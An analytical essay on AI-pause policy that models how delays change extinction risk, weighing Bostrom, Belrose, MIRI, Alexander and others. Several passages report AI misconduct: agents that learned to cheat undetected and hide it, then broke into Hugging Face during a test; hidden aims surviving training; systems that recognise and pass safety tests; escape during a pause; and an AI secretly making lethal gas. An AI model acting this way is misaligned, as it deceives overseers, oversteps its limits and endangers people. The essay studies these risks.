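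The second possibility is that the science of alignment matures while people keep using deep learning. Under a halt, researchers could still study existing models, which are much stronger than those of 2023, and would have time to develop interpretability and check one another's results. Eventually, they might have questions that only stronger models could answer. Some alignment methods, such as training on human ratings, make AI more useful as well as safer. The Technical Body would have to decide whether to allow either kind of work.

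AI systems could help with the research, but Scher and colleagues doubt that early ones could solve the problem quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous. Barnett and Scher would accept their help only if they had strong reasons to trust the systems.

Barnett and Scher also suggest making people more capable, either by improving human intelligence or through whole brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. More capable researchers might solve problems that today's researchers can't, and might better judge whether a solution works. This could easily be the slowest route, because if it depended on children born with greater abilities, the halt would have to last at least until they grew up. Other people would also find it hard to check these researchers' judgement, and a brain emulation that ran much faster than a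 person might raise its own safety questions.

Some proposals would let a single international project build advanced AI while everyone else stopped. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of compute, with an exemption for one international body. This would end the race, but it would not show that the project's systems were safe. If the same body built and certified the systems, it would face some of the pressure companies face when judging their own models.

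### If nobody can meet the condition

Critics can object that these routes may all fail. If the standard of proof is too high for anyone ever to meet, an indefinite halt is in effect a permanent ban. Voters might accept the restriction because they expected it to end, and each generation would go without whatever advanced AI could have given it. Supporters could reject any evidence as insufficient.

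The pessimists can reply that if nobody ever learns to build a superintelligence safely, nobody should ever build one. This is consistent, but it means supporters should openly defend the possibility of a permanent halt instead of relying on the word "indefinite". They could also say how much risk they would accept, since even a limit as strict as Greenblatt's 0.25% is easier to meet than a requirement of certainty.

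A halt might collapse before it became permanent. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They might then lift the halt out of fear of a rival, before the exit condition is met.

The earlier model of alignment research as a search for one discovery can include this. Suppose researchers need τ years on average to find a safe method, and a halt lasts L years on average before cheating, withdrawal or a mistaken approval ends it. If both chances stay constant from year to year, the probability that the discovery comes first is

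P = L / (L + τ)

| Average time to the discovery | Fixed two-year delay | Halt that lasts 10 years on average | Halt that lasts 30 years on average | Halt that lasts 100 years on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 5 years | 33% | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| τ = 30 years | 6% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| τ = 200 years | 1% | 5% | 13% | 33% |

The model assumes that governments recognise the discovery when it comes. On these numbers, an imperfect halt is far more likely than a two-year delay to last until the discovery, but it still leaves a large risk if the problem is as hard as the pessimists fear. With τ = 200, even a halt lasting a century on average would fail two times out of three.

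The halt might also slow the research, because nobody could study stronger systems. If it doubled τ from 30 years to 60, a halt lasting 30 years on average would succeed a third of the time instead of half. That is still about five times the chance of success with a two-year delay that doesn't slow the research. If such a discovery is impossible, the formula gives zero, and the halt can only postpone the catastrophe for as long as governments enforce it.

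## The case that lesser measures bring most of the benefit at lower cost

A halt could last for decades and still collapse before anyone had learned to build a superintelligence safely. Many people who take the danger seriously think a shorter, later or looser restriction would bring most of the protection with far fewer drawbacks. They argue that most of the danger arises near one critical level of capability, so stopping well before that level wastes time. They add that alignment researchers need to study the strongest models, and that people will die of diseases that advanced AI could have cured while development is stopped. They also fear that better chips and ideas would accumulate during a halt and make later progress sudden, and that the authorities enforcing it would be powerful enough to abuse the ban or never lift it.

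Nora Belrose made most of these points in the 2023 debate, in her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) has since put the argument about lives into mathematical form. Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned of the same danger that worries MIRI.

### What five extra years would remove

In the earlier model, the risk falls as p · exp(−t/τ), so t more years of alignment research remove a share 1 − exp(−t/τ) of the risk. The table compares a slowdown that gains five years of safety-focused work with a halt that lasts thirty years.

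| Pace of alignment research | Risk removed by five extra years | Risk removed by a thirty-year halt | Part of the halt's benefit that the five years provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 5 years | 63% | 99.8% | 63% |
| τ = 30 years | 15% | 63% | 24% |
| τ = 200 years | 2.5% | 14% | 18% |

If τ is 5, the critics are right that a lesser measure brings most of the benefit, because the first years of research remove most of the risk. If τ is 200, each year removes about the same tiny amount, so a measure that lasts a sixth as long brings roughly a sixth of the benefit. Someone who starts from a 90% risk may also find a 63% reduction too little, since a 33% chance of catastrophe would remain.

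Five years is also far more time than any slowdown now proposed would gain. Lifland expects a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to gain 3.5 to 5 months, which would remove only 6% to 8% of the risk even if τ is 5. The tenfold speed-up of safety research considered earlier would raise that to about half. So a mild slowdown would bring most of the benefit only if τ is small and AI provides a great deal of trustworthy help.

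### Critics who doubt the catastrophe itself

Other critics mainly dispute how likely extinction is. Breakthrough Journal, published by a think tank known for its optimism about technology, the Breakthrough Institute, ran one such argument by two writers who have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental doom. They say they have no special expertise in AI. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the remedies are less sweeping than alarmists suggest. They expect criminals and governments to do terrible damage with AI, and think the fixation on extinction distracts from that.

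They attribute the Hugging Face attack to how the agents were trained and tested, not to rebellion. In their account, training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then switched off its usual commercial safeguards and gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment. They compare such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find out how it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

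They also call the idea of misalignment incoherent, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys an order to design a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website for an answer, and because humanity has no single will for a model to follow. They are right that the word is used loosely, but we can still ask whether a system pursues the aims its developers intend, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company. The writers' account of how undetected cheating became a habit is close to the pessimists' first premise.

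The comparison with test flights also has a weakness, because engineers fly a prototype where a crash will hurt few people, but the agents attacked a real company outside the test.

The writers are more persuasive when they argue that the extinction scenarios are speculative. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, yet found it plausible that an AI could secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could commandeer factories to make gas couldn't use them to make warheads. That is a good question, but it could equally be a reason to take the nuclear scenario more seriously.

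If they are right, p is small and the worst likely harm comes from people misusing AI. A halt would then do little good, because MIRI's version leaves existing models in use, while better security and safeguards would address most of the problem. Belrose and Bostrom share much more of the pessimists' fear, so their objections are harder for supporters of a halt to dismiss.

### Waiting until the dangerous systems exist

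Bostrom divides the future into two periods. The first ends when developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he leaves loose on purpose. The second is any deliberate delay between then and full deployment. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second period, because researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

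In one of his scenarios, research removes the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A 1.3-year pause starting when AGI arrives would cut the risk by about 48%. The same pause taken earlier, while research removes only 5% a year, would cut it by about 6%. On these numbers, the late pause is the better choice if it has more than a 14% chance of starting in time.

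Bostrom then asks how long a pause should last, weighing the safety gains against deaths during the wait. If AGI were available today and carried a 50% risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, and at an 80% risk it would be 6.3 years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to slow down during scale-up and deployment.

Supporters of a halt can object that nobody has measured the rates, which Bostrom chose to illustrate a pattern. They also expect the windfall to be much smaller, because a system that powerful may behave well only while researchers are studying it.

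A more basic weakness of Bostrom's model is that catastrophe can happen only at launch. He acknowledges that real deployment would be more gradual, but the researchers in his model can keep a dangerous system in the laboratory for years without incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the company released them. If a system can escape during the pause, every additional month of study adds to the danger.

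Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, and in one scenario they lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. He assumes that a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test half the time. He concedes that such tests could not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that recognised the tests would pass them all, which would make its developers too confident.

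Even if Bostrom's rates are correct, they favor a late pause only when the alternative is an early pause of similar length. Thirty years of research at 5% a year would remove about 79% of the risk, while a late pause that was certain to happen would remove 48%. So whether an early stop wastes time depends on how long a stop governments will tolerate. If they will tolerate only a year or so, they should save it for the end. Bostrom adds that an early pause might convince people that pausing is useless, so that they refuse to do it again when it matters.

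### Learning from stronger models

Belrose's main argument is that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Engineers make something safe by watching it fail, correcting it and trying again, and she argues that a pause would stop alignment researchers from doing this with better models. She cites the period before 2020 as evidence, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study. She thinks they spent those years on theory and toy experiments that did little good and left misleading ideas behind. Astral Codex Ten recounts the long argument that followed, in which Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's early theoretical work had got some things right, including something like the direction alignment research later took.

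Belrose was also optimistic about the tools developers have. They can read and change every parameter of a neural network, whereas nobody can rewire a child's brain. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, uses all of them to compute each change. She argued that a secret plan to kill people would not improve a model's score in training, so gradient descent would tend to remove it.

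Pessimists answer that gradient descent also reinforces cheating that the graders miss, as happened with the agents of 2026, and that a hidden aim survives if it produces good scores during training. Belrose's confidence is therefore reasonable for aims that lower the score, but much less reasonable for aims that don't affect it until the system is powerful.

The pessimists' best reply to the argument that safety research needs stronger models is that researchers have not finished studying the ones they have. In 2023, the few alignment researchers Alexander asked told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. Today's models are much stronger, and researchers could keep studying them under a halt. But a halt in 2023 would have prevented everyone from learning how the agents of 2026 behave, and that behavior is some of the pessimists' best evidence.

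If the lack of stronger models makes alignment research k times slower, τ in the model of risk and delay becomes k · τ, and a halt has to last k times as long as a slowdown to remove the same share of the risk. If k is 3 and τ would otherwise be 5 years, a halt takes fifteen years to remove the 63% of the risk that a slowdown removes in five. That is a serious drawback, but a halt can last fifteen years. The objection is decisive only if research without stronger models eventually stops altogether, and neither side has shown whether it would.

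### People who die while everyone waits

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and his simplest model contains one choice: launch a superintelligence now or never. Without it, he gives the average living person another 40 years. With a safe one, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

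(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The limit falls to 33% if superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life.

His next model allows people to wait while research makes AI safer, at the cost of deaths from other causes. It uses the same falling risk curve as the model above. Bostrom sets the yearly death rate at m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. With those rates, the wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

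t* = τ · ln[ p · (m₀ + 1/τ) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch immediately. Many economists give distant years less weight than near ones. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes versions with such a discount, and the second figure in each cell below uses a discount of 3% a year.

| Starting risk | τ = 5 years | τ = 30 years | τ = 200 years |
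|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait; 3 months | No wait; no wait | No wait; no wait |
| 50% | 8 years; 8 years | 5 years; 18 years | No wait; 42 years |
| 90% | 11 years; 11 years | 23 years; 36 years | 21 years; 160 years |

Most of the waits are shorter than the halt MIRI wants, and some are zero. Some also end in launches that few people would accept. With a starting risk of 90% and τ = 200, the 21-year wait ends with an 81% chance of killing everyone. Launching still comes out ahead, because a 19% chance of 1,400 years is worth more, on average, than a certain 40. Discounting by only 3% a year stretches that wait to 160 years. So when research is slow, the recommended wait depends heavily on how people value a very long life they might never get.

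Bostrom says he did not mean these results as policy advice. He counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. In a 2003 paper, he showed that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction. He also considers fairness among the living. Giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and healthy people can wait longer.

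The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At its constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, about 205 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would die in the first year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people alive are young enough that their risk of dying in the next few years is far below the average over their lives.

A direct count, with the real number of deaths, shows more clearly when a delay is worth its price. About 310 million people would die of other causes during a five-year delay. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would have saved them all, which is generous to the critics. They lose only the chance that an immediate launch would have gone well, or more exactly the chance that remains after the research has lowered the risk. If R is the risk after five years, N the number of people alive and D the number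 who die while waiting, then

lives saved by the delay = (p − R) · N, and lives lost to it = D · (1 − R)

| Starting risk | τ = 5 years | τ = 30 years | τ = 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 520 million saved, 300 million lost | 130 million saved, 280 million lost | 20 million saved, 280 million lost |
| 90% | 4.7 billion saved, 210 million lost | 1.1 billion saved, 74 million lost | 180 million saved, 38 million lost |

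For someone who starts from the 10% risk that Soares calls mainstream, the delay saves more lives than it loses only if τ is below about 11 years. Two such people can agree on the danger, the deaths and the value of a life, and still disagree about the delay because they expect research to make AI safer at different speeds. For someone who starts from 90%, the delay saves more lives than it loses in every column, since an immediate launch would probably save nobody.

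At today's rate, nearly 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, about 23% of the present population. If the starting risk is lower than 23%, such a halt would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent, however good the research is. So the critics' point about lives holds for any value of τ, at least against a long halt and for people who think the risk is moderate and count only the living.

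Supporters of a halt reject those conditions. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, and people who give those generations serious weight will accept a long wait. Supporters can add that a halt would not stop medical progress. MIRI's draft agreement allows for AI in drug discovery, and Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing without AGI would be a reason to wait much longer.

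Not all living people think haste is in their interest. Christiano told his audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

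Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, which leave people no time to notice and correct problems. She also thought a pause would make such a jump more likely. Most proposals in 2023 restricted model training but not chip development. From 2006 to 2021, the amount of computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years, and developers could use all of it at once when the pause ended.

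Anthropic's illustration of progress, used earlier, has effective compute growing ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold gain equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. If algorithms had also kept improving threefold a year for ten years, training would be about 59,000 times more efficient. By this rough calculation, the two gains together could produce a jump of more than six years of progress as soon as developers had built the data centres and trained the models.

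The halt MIRI wants would shrink the jump by restricting research on algorithms and better AI chips. If those restrictions slowed algorithmic improvement to 1.2-fold a year while chips kept getting cheaper at the old rate, the jump after ten years would be about two years of progress. Chips might also accumulate in data centres, since monitored factories could keep making them.

Governments could lift a halt in stages, and a slowdown with a cap that rises a little each year would add capacity steadily. Belrose accepted that a gradual end was possible in theory but doubted that governments would manage it. She expected the end of a pause to become a political fight that had little to do with the state of safety research. Progress in countries outside the pause would also put pressure on participating countries to end it quickly.

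The danger of the jump depends on why the halt ends. If researchers have learned to build a superintelligence safely, developers can use the accumulated chips and ideas with much less risk. If the halt collapses first, the jump comes while alignment is still unsolved. An early collapse becomes more likely as τ grows, so this objection is stronger when research is slow. That is a problem for the pessimists, who think τ is very large. They can answer that developing AI without a halt would bring the same danger sooner.

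### Power, permanence and stagnation

Belrose opposed a global pause even if governments could achieve one. She argued that the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Bostrom lists the same risk among the ways a pause could backfire, and thinks it would be greatest under a strict international ban. If the ban allowed exceptions for national security, it might move AI from companies to armies, with less public scrutiny.

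He is much more comfortable with a leading developer pausing to use its lead for safety work. That pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. By his account, though, any lead is now only a few months, so this option may not provide much time.

Alexander thinks it is silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because he thinks global treaties fail by going unsigned or by not working. He argues that ordinary people might welcome a ban on AI until it interfered with their laptops. David Manheim made a similar reply to Belrose in 2023, arguing that most treaties do some good without achieving everything and that none so far has produced global tyranny.

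Neither reply fully answers Matthew Barnett, who argued that a ban on AI would have to be stricter than earlier bans because it could allow no exceptions anywhere. As training becomes cheaper, governments would have to put increasing pressure on other countries and their own citizens, or let the ban collapse. MIRI's team faces the same problem with home computers, which it thinks nobody should monitor. A halt without such monitoring would give governments less power, but it probably could not last for generations.

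The pessimists' best answer is that AI development also concentrates power. Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, opposed rules that would confine AI to a few large companies, but he also thought that AI might give dictators and corporations servants more loyal than any human. If a superintelligence takes over, or one government or company controls it, people everywhere lose far more freedom than they would to chip inspectors. That comparison favours a halt for anyone who expects a takeover. Someone who puts the chance at a few per cent can reasonably fear the inspectors more, and the pace of alignment research doesn't settle which of them is right.

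A ban might also stay in force after the reasons for it are gone. Bostrom describes how this could happen without bad intentions. The people who control the launch of a superintelligence will usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and when those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Competition normally prevents endless delay, but a single international body would have no competitors. This worry applies to MIRI's draft, in which either of two governments can keep the restrictions in force by refusing to change them.

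Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that if nobody ever built advanced AI, humanity would more likely than not be dead or in steep decline within a century. He thought the most likely cause was engineered diseases, followed by stagnation and failing institutions. His forecast for a world without advanced AI is one person's guess, and it combines extinction with decline, from which people can recover.

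*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which Binder published in 2021, weighs dangers of this kind against the risk of launching a superintelligence. Suppose the world without advanced AI faces a constant yearly chance h of ruin, and a safe superintelligence would remove it. If the current risk of a launch is R, another year of research lowers it by about R/τ. The year's wait also brings a chance h of ruin, which matters only if the launch would have gone well. The gain and the loss balance when

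R / (1 − R) = h · τ

A 50% chance of ruin within a century corresponds to an h of about 0.7% a year. The table shows the best waiting time for that value and for a safer world in which h is 0.1%.

| Starting risk from AI | Yearly danger without AI | τ = 5 years | τ = 30 years | τ = 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 9 years | 4 to 5 years | No wait |
| 90% | 0.7% | 16 years | About 50 years | 87 years |
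| 20% | 0.1% | 18 years | 58 years | 36 years |

The first row uses Alexander's own estimates, and its short waits fit his preference for brief, well-timed pauses. In that row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 3%, if τ is 5. Binder was similarly surprised that a risk of a few per cent could so easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

The other rows support the pessimists. Someone who starts from a 90% risk should wait for decades even in Alexander's dangerous world, unless research is very quick. In the calmer world, even someone who starts from 20% should wait at least 18 years. So the threat of stagnation is a good reason to oppose a permanent ban, but it is a reason to oppose a halt of a few decades only if life without advanced AI is about as dangerous as Alexander fears.

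## What to support if a halt is unlikely

People who agree that a halt is the best policy can still campaign for different things. Some ask governments for a waiting period because it might actually become law, while others ask for nothing less than a halt. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz advises people to ask first whether they would ideally want a pause, and then how to get one.

The earlier comparison of a halt with a two-year slowdown assumed that getting one has no effect on the chance of getting the other. Suppose that it does. Let h be the chance of a halt if there is no slowdown, h′ the chance if there is one, and s the amount of risk that the slowdown removes. If a halt would remove the whole starting risk of 0.9, as before, the slowdown is worth having when

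s + (0.9 − s) · h′ > 0.9 · h

For someone who is certain that a little more time will not help, s is only about 0.009. If a halt has a 10% chance, a slowdown that lowers this chance to 9% does more harm than good, and one that raises it to 11% is worth about twice as much as one that leaves it at 10%. For someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that a little more time will not help, s is 0.21. The slowdown is then worth having even if it rules out a halt, unless the halt had more than a 23% chance to begin with. Convinced pessimists therefore care a great deal about whether partial measures help or hinder a halt, while more moderate people can mostly ignore the question.

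### Partial measures as substitutes

In 2023, as companies were starting to adopt threshold pauses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argued that partial measures make a halt harder to achieve. Safety researchers, investors and politicians kept telling them that stopping would be best but is infeasible, so one should argue for something feasible. They also said it was better to keep quiet about wanting a stop, because people who endorse extreme ideas lose credibility. Leahy and Alfour call keeping quiet in this way lying, even when every sentence is literally true, because it predictably leaves the public believing something false.

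They also thought it was bad strategy. People repeatedly told them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to keep scaling. They complained that Amodei had used his company's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Christiano's organisation had called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. A politician who hears this from worried experts has little reason to consider stopping.

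One reader of the essay replied that arguing for a second choice isn't lying. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20. Another reader doubted that most people in these organisations really wanted a stop, and feared that campaigners would start treating honest disagreement as secret dishonesty. Both replies are fair. Karnofsky, for example, promoted threshold pauses while writing openly that he would prefer a worldwide stop.

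But honesty doesn't settle the strategic question, since a weak policy can reassure the public even when its backers are honest. Anthropic's promise to pause was a prominent alternative to a moratorium for more than two years before the company dropped it.

A weak law can do more damage than a weak promise, because it can displace stronger laws. The bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in October 2026 would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill seemed meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems while making it extremely hard for the federal government to block them. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticism of Anthropic by listing costly things the company had done, such as delaying a model and supporting export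 controls on chips.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom, and concludes that the industry should not set the pace. Amodei had compared METR's monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. In a summary of his own article, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Karpf answers that bank regulators matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. He adds that Amodei's worries did not make him delay Anthropic's initial public offering.

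### Partial measures as steps

Supporters of partial measures reply that a halt needs chip registers, inspectors and legal powers that don't exist yet. MIRI accepts much of this, so its staff proposed building an off switch first.

Restraint also takes practice, which is partly why Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. The company's staff would have to decide each day which uses of a new model count as capability research, and inspectors enforcing a ban on such research would face the same question. In the 2023 discussion of Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant similarly thought pauses useful only if people spent them building institutions that would reduce the risk afterwards.

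Some measures would be much more useful than others if a halt came later. A register of large chip clusters would help even if the law that created it limited nothing, and so would a government power to block training inside companies. Under a company's own threshold policy, staff learn to test models, but nobody outside the company gains the power to stop those models. Pessimists can support the register and the blocking power without giving up much, as long as they say openly that they want more.

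In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who has spent years studying the risks of AI, thinks worried people spend too much effort trying to get regulation exactly right. She argues that the main effect of a badly designed rule is often an unintended slowdown, which is much less dangerous than regulating too little. She is right about most mistakes, but a law that overrides stronger laws weakens regulation.

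It is also unclear how unlikely a halt is. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The pollster David Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action, even among people who heard about the risk from China before answering. Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, said that in the autumn about six members of Congress dropped in on a meeting he had arranged with one. But the national poll combines support for slowing and stopping, and voters ranked AI only 22nd among 39 issues, so this is better evidence that some restriction will pass than that a halt will.

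The chance of a halt also depends on how many people ask for one. Leahy and Alfour told readers who felt trapped by the range of politically acceptable ideas that they set that range themselves.

### Whether to stop alone

In September 2026 the argument moved to what people inside the companies should do. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". In *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, Sharma and Monalisa explain the reasoning he described, by which a company can recognise the danger and still conclude that it cannot slow down because its competitors won't. Elmore, of PauseAI US, rejects this excuse. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI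 & Anthropic*.

Alexander answered this kind of view in "Against SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). By his definition, which Mowshowitz quotes, SURA requires companies that take alignment seriously to stop regardless of what their rivals do. Employees who take it seriously must quit, even if they work on safety, and countries that take it seriously must restrict AI even if others keep racing.

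Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but doubts that it will happen. He thinks a fallback, Plan C, succeeds in many of the futures where humanity survives. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies build as large a lead as they can, then agree to pause among themselves just before AI becomes really dangerous. They use the pause to make one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Persuading the careful companies to stop now, or their best people to leave, uses up the lead that this plan needs.

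Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, agrees with Alexander. He argues that safety measures are expensive and only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If the leaders paused, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason than most to want a stop now. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent.

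Plan C depends heavily on the size of the lead. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect companies to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. CA23, a pseudonymous critic, expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). In the earlier model, if alignment research goes well (τ = 5) and AI speeds it up tenfold, a lead of 6 to 12 months would remove 63% to 86% of the risk, while a one-month lead would remove about 15%.

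Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and he doesn't accept that somebody else would build it anyway as such a reason. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that the world should prepare for Plan C while working for Plan A, since nobody knows which it will get, but he doesn't think every person has to do both. He adds that full-scale SURA, with all the careful people leaving at once, would hurt Plan C, whereas a few people quitting and raising the alarm could help both plans. Shor's figures give this some support, since AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week after Coxon resigned as in the whole previous year.

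Buterin objects that Plan C amounts to the same thing as the openly nationalist wish to win the race. Supporters of either reason that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good people, so they must build it first. Every side can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. He wants a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. If both attempts fail, he would not ask the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting or one country to give up its nuclear weapons alone. Pace instead compares the race to drug cartels arming to overthrow a government while some citizens arm to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy later. In this comparison, a government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens.

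The right analogy depends on what happens if the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't threaten to destroy Ukraine. But if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, one built by a careful company is still a threat to everyone, and Pace's comparison is closer. Alexander's is closer if careful companies have much better odds of aligning one than careless companies do.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

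*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability research as well. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with the whole industry. Staff move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

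A small example with invented numbers shows why this can be better than both racing and stopping for good. Each number represents how good an outcome is for company A.

| What A does | B races | B stops for good | B pauses, but resumes if A races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 4 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Stops for good | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Pauses, but resumes if B races | 3.5 | 10 | 10 |

A conditional pause removes the reward for racing against a party that has stopped. If B stops for good, A does best by racing, which gets it 12 instead of 10. If B's pause is conditional, racing gets A only 4.5, so A does better by joining the pause.

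Now suppose A doesn't know whether B will race regardless or is ready to pause for as long as A does, and let q be the chance that B is ready. A conditional pause beats racing when

3.5 · (1 − q) + 10 · q > 4 · (1 − q) + 4.5 · q

This holds if q is above about 8%. Stopping permanently beats racing only if q is above about 35%, and it never beats the conditional pause.

Someone who is certain that any superintelligence kills everyone would put 0 in every cell where either company races. A then loses nothing by stopping for good, even if B keeps racing. This is why SURA makes sense to people who think alignment is hopeless with current methods, and much less sense to Alexander.

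The loss from a failed pause will probably grow over time. Rodriguez explains that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind. Once a rival's AI systems do all the research, a month's pause could put the company several months behind, and the gap would keep growing. If a failed pause left A with 2 points instead of 3.5, A would need q to be above 27%. A limited pause is therefore more worth trying early than late, contrary to Bostrom's advice to save a pause for the end.

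Under another kind of conditional pause, no company would have to stop until all had agreed to. On 21 March 2026, the campaign StopTheRace.ai planned to protest outside AI companies, asking them to promise to stop research if every other AI company in the world agreed to do the same. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like this in principle, while Anthropic had shown interest without committing itself. Scott Alexander found the request reasonable but so unlikely to succeed that the protests would mainly raise awareness. A single refusal would defeat the plan. If ten other companies were each 80% likely to agree, independently, the chance of all ten agreeing would be only about 11%.

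Irving also denies that such promises are simply easier to get than a pause. A company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, which companies seldom do. His own plan has some of the same difficulty, because a rival might slow down a little and claim to have followed.

### Rivalry with China

Amodei calls a stop "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Some people raise the same objection to a pause that would also bind China. In Astral Codex Ten's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the opponent answers each proposal for a mutual pause by complaining that China would race ahead. The supporter finally protests that there are real worries to discuss, such as China refusing to agree, or agreeing and then cheating in secret.

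MIRI answers that nobody can win this race. If a superintelligence built in either country would kill everyone in both, each government is better off with a treaty that stops both, even if it doesn't trust or like the other. Each needs only a way to check that the other is complying.

This works on governments that believe the danger is large enough. In the example above, winning alone is worth 12 and a mutual stop is worth 10. If winning might kill everyone, an outcome worth 0, a government still prefers to win until the chance of that passes about 17%. On these invented numbers, a leader who accepted the 10% risk that Soares calls mainstream would still be tempted to race, and one who shared MIRI's view would not. Fear is therefore unlikely to hold a treaty together unless leaders are very afraid, and the treaty would also need inspections that make cheating hard.

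Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project propose that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, based on either the group's own plan or MIRI's draft agreement. It should resume research only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to reach superintelligence regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. This resembles Irving's limited pause, but with countries in place of companies.

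Amodei seems to think the United States could make the risk very small without such a deal. Lifland disagrees because the American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed.

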